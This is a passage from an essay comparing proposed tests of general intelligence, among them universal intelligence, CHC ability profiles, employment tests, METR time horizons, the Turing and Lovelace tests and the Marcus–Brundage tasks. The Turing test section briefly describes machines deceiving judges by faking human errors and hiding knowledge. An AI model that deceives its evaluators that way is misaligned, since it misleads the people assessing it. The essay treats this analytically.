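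Models are less reliable at doing this kind of explaining themselves. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) describes an attempt to have two AI coding agents turn its Lean proofs into ordinary mathematical prose. The drafts stayed hard to read despite repeated instructions, so the researchers wrote the main ideas largely by hand, then had a model produce new Lean proofs that followed those ideas. This was one team's experience and not a systematic test, but McBurnett reports that Tao also calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones.

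If mathematicians extract a powerful new concept from one of these proofs, it won't be obvious whether they or Claude built it. A proof might contain a pattern that Claude never treated as a unit, just as the baker's notebooks contained the weights of flour and water long before she divided one by the other and arrived at the concept of hydration. In that case, the person who noticed the pattern would deserve most of the credit. But if Claude had defined the pattern, used it in many places and used it again on a different problem, the reader would only have been learning Claude's concept.

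## Other proposed tests of generality

Games and open problems each test only a few abilities. Some researchers have proposed tests meant to cover general intelligence as a whole, which differ mainly in their definition of generality. It may mean succeeding in every possible environment, having all the human faculties, being able to do people's jobs, or being able to convince or surprise a human judge.

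### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, one of the two people who came up with the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays points. Their formula is

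Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ].

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E contains every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

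One of their examples is the Two Coins Game, in which the agent must guess, before two tossed coins settle, how many will land heads. With fair coins, a guess of one head is right half the time, and a guess of none or two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The total reward stays within 1 if the first prize is half a point and the prize halves in each later round.

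This toy calculation assumes there are only three environments. The first rewards the agent for doing something different from what it did last time, the second is the Two Coins Game with fair coins, and the third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that can't play chess. The other is a chess machine that repeats the same action in any other game, so it always guesses no heads in the Two Coins Game. The program lengths are invented and much too short to be realistic.

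| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do something different | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two Coins Game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The chess machine scores 0.25 ÷ 8 + 1 ÷ 64, or about 0.05. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, a real chess computer, would also have very low universal intelligence because it can do only one thing.

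They also show that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought the best rewards will usually beat one that acts at random. But it can't learn the pattern in the first game above, because it doesn't take its own last action into account, whereas an agent that remembers two steps can. In another game, only an agent that looks ahead will reliably climb a playground slide, because resting at the bottom earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down on the next turn for a much larger one.

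Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The weighting also favours agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 for the fifth.

Nobody can compute an agent's exact score. To show that a 100-bit program is the shortest one that simulates an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite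 set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

A more damaging objection is that the wide range of environments hardly affects the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight. It adds that a genius who was bad at very simple things would get a low score.

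### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, known technically as the reference machine. In a language with built-in commands for chess, chess might take only 2 bits and the first game 6. The learner's score would then fall to 0.8 ÷ 64 + 0.4 ÷ 8, or about 0.06, and the chess machine's would rise to 0.25 ÷ 8 + 1 ÷ 4, or about 0.28, putting the chess machine ahead even though neither agent has changed.

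Changing the language can lengthen the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages. This may hardly matter for a program of a million bits, but a weight halves with every added bit, so four extra bits divide it by 16.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how bad the problem can get. A simplified version of the argument follows.

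1. Imagine an environment that pays the full reward of 1 as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets no further reward.
2. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight and divides the remaining 1% among all the others.
3. An agent that always does nothing now scores at least 0.99.
4. An agent that acts on its first turn can't score more than 0.01, even if it does perfectly everywhere else.

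The same construction works for any computable behaviour, so almost any agent scores very well on some reference machine. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but scores close to zero on some other machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

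A defender can reply that nobody would seriously use such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no principled way to pick a natural one. For example, we could accept only machines with a short translator to some ordinary language, but then we would have to choose the language.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, were more optimistic about ordinary choices of reference machine. They expected the choice to matter, but perhaps not so much that a useful test was impossible. They note that a language designed for lists would give more weight to environments involving lists, and one based on logical rules would favour agents that are good at logic. Choosing a reference machine is therefore a bit like choosing the subjects of an exam, the kind of human decision the measure was supposed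 to avoid.

The measure is also a poor test of the ability to build new concepts. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis, and only agents with limited time and memory need to build concepts to find good hypotheses quickly. A high score doesn't guarantee curiosity either. If AIXI's reference machine gives enough weight to environments that punish any departure from a routine, AIXI may stick to the routine and never learn whether departing from it is really punished.

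### Practical versions

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes an obvious substitute for the full formula, which is to test an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results. Legg and Veness built such a test by generating random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and using each one as an environment. If every bit is random, a particular 20-bit program has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of coming up, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. The team discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond and reversed the rewards in half of the cases so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

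Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that many randomly chosen environments are useless for comparing agents, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. They would allow only environments in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different rewards within a set number of moves. This excludes the trap in the argument above, where nothing the agent does after one wrong action makes any difference. They also replace K with a computable quantity, the length of the program plus a penalty for slow responses.

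The proposed anytime test adapts to the agent's level, and testers can stop it whenever they like, though the score becomes more accurate the longer it runs. It should work for people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrials, because it uses rewards instead of verbal instructions.

*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) reports a small trial in which people did no better on a prototype intelligence test than Q-learning, a simple algorithm from 1989 that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Anyone who relied on the scores would have to conclude that this short program was as intelligent as a person. Insa Cabrera attributes the result partly to simplifications in the prototype, which seems right. Legg and Hutter had left open a more interesting explanation, that people are specialised for the world their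 senses show them and may not be especially good at arbitrary environments.

### A profile of human faculties

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately make human abilities the standard. They use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of human test results. They test ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, with small tasks like those psychologists give to people.

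| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

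Hendrycks and colleagues give no scores for later models, which would probably do better. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from simple feedback, as in a card-sorting game where the player hears only "right" or "wrong". But models that score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 can evidently do something similar.

The definition describes tasks but doesn't fix a set of questions, so testers can write new questions or use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the tests, but it also means that two testers may give the same model different scores.

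The total score can hide the lack of a whole ability, such as long-term memory, or a gap within one. Retrieval is worth 10%, with 6% for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and 4% for not making things up. A system that invented an answer whenever its memory failed could therefore score 96% overall. GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 percentage points for fluency and none of the 4 for not making things up.

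The total depends on the choice of categories as much as on the weights. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics all depend heavily on material that is plentiful in training text, and GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for them but only 28 of the other 70. If we combined the three into one ability and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 47%.

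One way to expose a missing ability is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root instead of adding them. A system with 90% in every ability would still get 90%, but one with nine perfect scores and a zero would get zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero too, so the result wouldn't show any of the progress between them. A single number can't both expose missing abilities and show progress well, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside it.

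It is also unclear which aids a system may use. Hendrycks and colleagues say that models use long contexts to work around poor long-term memory, and search engines to work around poor recall. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that these can create an illusion of generality. But they tested GPT-5 in a mode that can reason at length in writing before it answers, which is arguably a workaround for weak reasoning. People also rely on aids. Someone who checks her diary every morning can hold a job that would otherwise require a better memory. If a model keeps and uses its notes reliably, a score of zero for memory reflects its design more than its abilities.

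Even a true score of zero on one ability doesn't necessarily rule out general intelligence. If general intelligence required every ability, Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories after his operation, would not qualify.

### DeepMind's version

For each of their ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues report how a system compares with a sample of adults, without combining the results into a total score. A system might score higher than 95% of people in reasoning, for example, but higher than only 20% in social cognition. The profiles they show are for imaginary systems, so the protocol has not yet produced a result for a real one.

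Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they explicitly list concept formation, one of their six kinds of learning. They define it as abstracting the key features of objects, events and ideas to form categories and concepts. Under metacognition they include knowing one's own limitations, noticing errors and being well calibrated. Their list also includes abductive reasoning, which involves inventing explanations, and discovering new scientific knowledge.

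Many of the abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss are easier to list than to measure. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, learning, attention and social cognition. They don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, partly because people disagree about whether a novel product is good.

Averaging can also hide a weakness within a faculty. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on each of five kinds of learning and zero on concept formation. Its average for learning is 75. If the median adult averages 70, the profile will place the system above the median adult in learning, even though it can't form concepts. Testers could prevent this by reporting every ability separately, but the profile would be much longer. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tasks and mention statistical methods more sophisticated than a plain average.

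Such a gap is more likely if benchmark scores share a common factor only because developers have worked on each ability that has a benchmark. Concept formation is the sort of ability they might then have left out.

A test of concept formation typically shows someone examples that belong to an unnamed category and examples that don't, then asks about new cases. The solver has to find the concept, but knows that one exists and that the examples illustrate it. The task is therefore easier than the problem Joseph Black faced with heat, because nobody had told him that he needed a second quantity.

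### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and some tests are meant to measure the ability to do such work directly. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of jobs ordinarily done by people that machines could do acceptably.

That share depends on whether we count occupations or workers. If AI can do 300 of 1,000 occupations, and those 300 employ 60% of all workers, its score is 30% by occupation and 60% by worker. There is no agreed list of jobs or standard for acceptable work, so nobody can give an official current score. Benchmarks of office work are a rough substitute, and Astra's results on them were uneven.

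The main objection is that a thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, could together pass the test even though none of them was general. Nilsson saw this problem and wanted researchers to build systems that could learn jobs through teaching and experience, as people do. A test of such a system would have to include the training period.

Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a test based on work that lasts several days. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs the work. For instance, the judge might train the subject as a call centre operator and have it take calls, giving it feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

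Developers can't tune a model to the task in Ng's test because nobody sees it in advance. Ng objects that nearly all of today's benchmarks use fixed questions, which developers tune their models to, at least indirectly. The judge can also design the task to expose a suspected weakness. In January 2026 Ng suggested holding a competition, and thought it would be useful even if every system failed, because the failures would reduce the hype about AGI.

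But success at one job doesn't show that a system can do others. A system that could do half of all remote jobs would pass on one randomly chosen job half of the time, and on five in a row about 3% of the time. Even 20 passes in a row would not be conclusive, since a system that could do 86% of jobs would manage that about 5% of the time. A thorough test would take months, because each job would take several days and skilled people would have to do the same work for comparison.

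Ng's test can reward a system for admitting ignorance, though it doesn't have to. A call centre operator who checks with a supervisor avoids the trouble caused by inventing a refund policy, and a sensible judge would take that into account. Few jobs require new concepts, however, so an accountant who never forms one would easily pass the test in her own profession.

The test also leaves out physical work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use them. This is a good test of whether a robot can cope with an ordinary unfamiliar place, but it covers only a small part of general intelligence.

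### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half of the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

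The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs, so it can overstate what a model can do. Astra's horizon of about 12 hours shrinks to 70 minutes if the required success rate is 80%. If we fit an S-shaped curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length) to those two points, the 90% horizon is about 18 minutes and the 99% horizon about 19 seconds. The 99% figure is not a reliable estimate, because it lies far outside the data and some failures may come from faulty tasks. It still shows that the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate.

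Task length also doesn't measure novelty. A 27-hour task may consist of many familiar steps, and an idea that takes a minute to explain may take centuries to find. METR's method can't assign a length to an unsolved problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no human time to record.

The method will also become more expensive. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours within a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR would have to pay skilled people for weeks to get one measurement.

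Unlike most benchmark scores, time horizons have no maximum, so they don't saturate as long as METR can keep finding longer tasks. But they measure how much independent work a model can do in a particular kind of job, and a model with a long horizon in software may have a much shorter one in nursing or diplomacy.

### Convincing a judge

The oldest proposal is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation with a judge. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

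In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests. When GPT-4.5 was told to act as a particular sort of person, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people it competed against. Without that persona, the figure was 36%. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how human it seemed.

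Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that the Turing test measures humanity rather than intelligence, gives no score and needs a human judge. Ng points to the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the test, where imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. Turing anticipated something like this in an imagined conversation where the machine is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764. It waits about 30 seconds and then gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

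A machine may therefore have to hide information it has, which is different from recognising when it lacks information. If someone asks for the populations of twenty obscure towns, the convincing reply is "I have no idea", even if the machine could give them all correctly.

The test has an advantage over a fixed benchmark because the judge can ask about anything and follow up on a suspicious answer. Expert judges with several hours could explain an unfamiliar game, or introduce a made-up concept and ask the machine to apply it. A pass would then be much better evidence of generality than a pass after five minutes of small talk, though the machine would still need to imitate human weaknesses.

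### Surprising the designers

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test of originality. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. A machine passes if it produces something that its designers can't explain, even with time to investigate and everything they know about how the machine works. It must be able to do this repeatedly, to rule out a fluke.

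This was a demanding standard for the programs of 2001. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a program that produced short stories, but they could explain every story from the knowledge and rules they had given it.

For modern language models, the test is either far too easy or impossible, depending on what counts as an explanation. Developers can't usually explain in detail why a model wrote one sentence and not another, so even a dull limerick might pass. But they could in principle repeat the model's calculation step by step, and if a record of every multiplication counts as an explanation, no computer program will ever pass.

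A pass also depends on how much the designers understand. Suppose a model writes a remarkable poem in 2026 and nobody can explain how, but in 2030 researchers with better methods of examining models work out exactly how it wrote the poem. The poem would pass in 2026 and fail in 2030, although neither the model nor the poem had changed. We don't normally think that people become less creative when psychologists learn more about them.

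The AGI Society's comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test. A new Lovelace test result wouldn't help much until someone decided what counts as explaining how a system produced its output. It would be more useful to ask whether the output contains an idea that solves further problems. A chain of theta lifts can meet that criterion even if mathematicians eventually understand every detail of how Claude came up with it.

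### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

At the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. According to the AGI Society, the two regard eight successes as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus referred to the tasks when he responded to Huang's announcement in September 2026.

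Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about the plot and the characters' motives. Others are to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts or cases, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

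A system that did everything except those three would have seven successes, and the test requires eight. To pass, a system must therefore do at least one thing that would win a human a famous prize. Most well-educated adults never do this, and most can't write 10,000 lines of code. The test is much stricter than requiring a system to match a well-educated adult, so failing it would be weak evidence that the system lacked general intelligence in that sense.

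It is also unclear whether one system has to do all the work. The AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and that the weaker Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Astra's part resembles one of the ten tasks, but the overall achievement took two systems. If eight different systems each did one task, AI as a whole would have done eight, but this would not show that any of them was general, just as a thousand specialised programs would not in Nilsson's test.

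The tasks also have strengths. New films and novels keep coming out after a model's training has ended, so part of the test always uses new material. The ban on invented facts and cases penalises a model for guessing when it doesn't know. Only the scientific discovery seems likely to need a concept new to humanity, but a system can skip it and still complete eight tasks.

### How the tests compare

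The table compares these proposals with ARC-AGI-3 and with tests that train a model only on data from an earlier period. A concept counts as new here if it is new to the system, whether or not people already have it.

| Test | Can the tasks change after the system is built? | Does it reward admitting ignorance? | Does it require a new concept? | Who or what decides success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
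| Universal intelligence | No, it covers all environments from the start | No | Not for an ideal agent | The rewards, weighted by the reference machine |
| Anytime test | Yes, testers generate new environments | No, but exploring can pay | Sometimes | The rewards in each environment |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Yes, within fixed categories | A little, up to 4% | Rarely | Human graders |
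| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Yes, within fixed categories | Yes, under metacognition | Yes, in tests of concept formation | Task scores, compared with a sample of adults |
| Employment test | Only as jobs change | If the job does | Rarely | Whoever judges the work |
| Turing-AGI test | Yes, a judge designs the work | If the judge does | Only if the judge includes it | A judge, by comparison with a professional |
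| Time horizons | When METR adds tasks | No | Rarely | Mostly checkable answers |
| Turing test | Yes, during the conversation | Only where a person would be ignorant | Only if the judge asks for it | A judge |
| Lovelace test | There are no set tasks | No | Not necessarily | The system's designers |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Partly, through new films, books and games | Indirectly, by penalising inventions | Possibly, for the scientific discovery | A panel of judges |
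| ARC-AGI-3 | No, but most games are private | No, but exploring can pay | Possibly, unless training supplied it | A program that counts moves |
| Training only on the past | Yes, testers can choose other discoveries | No | Yes, for discoveries such as relativity | People who know the later theory |
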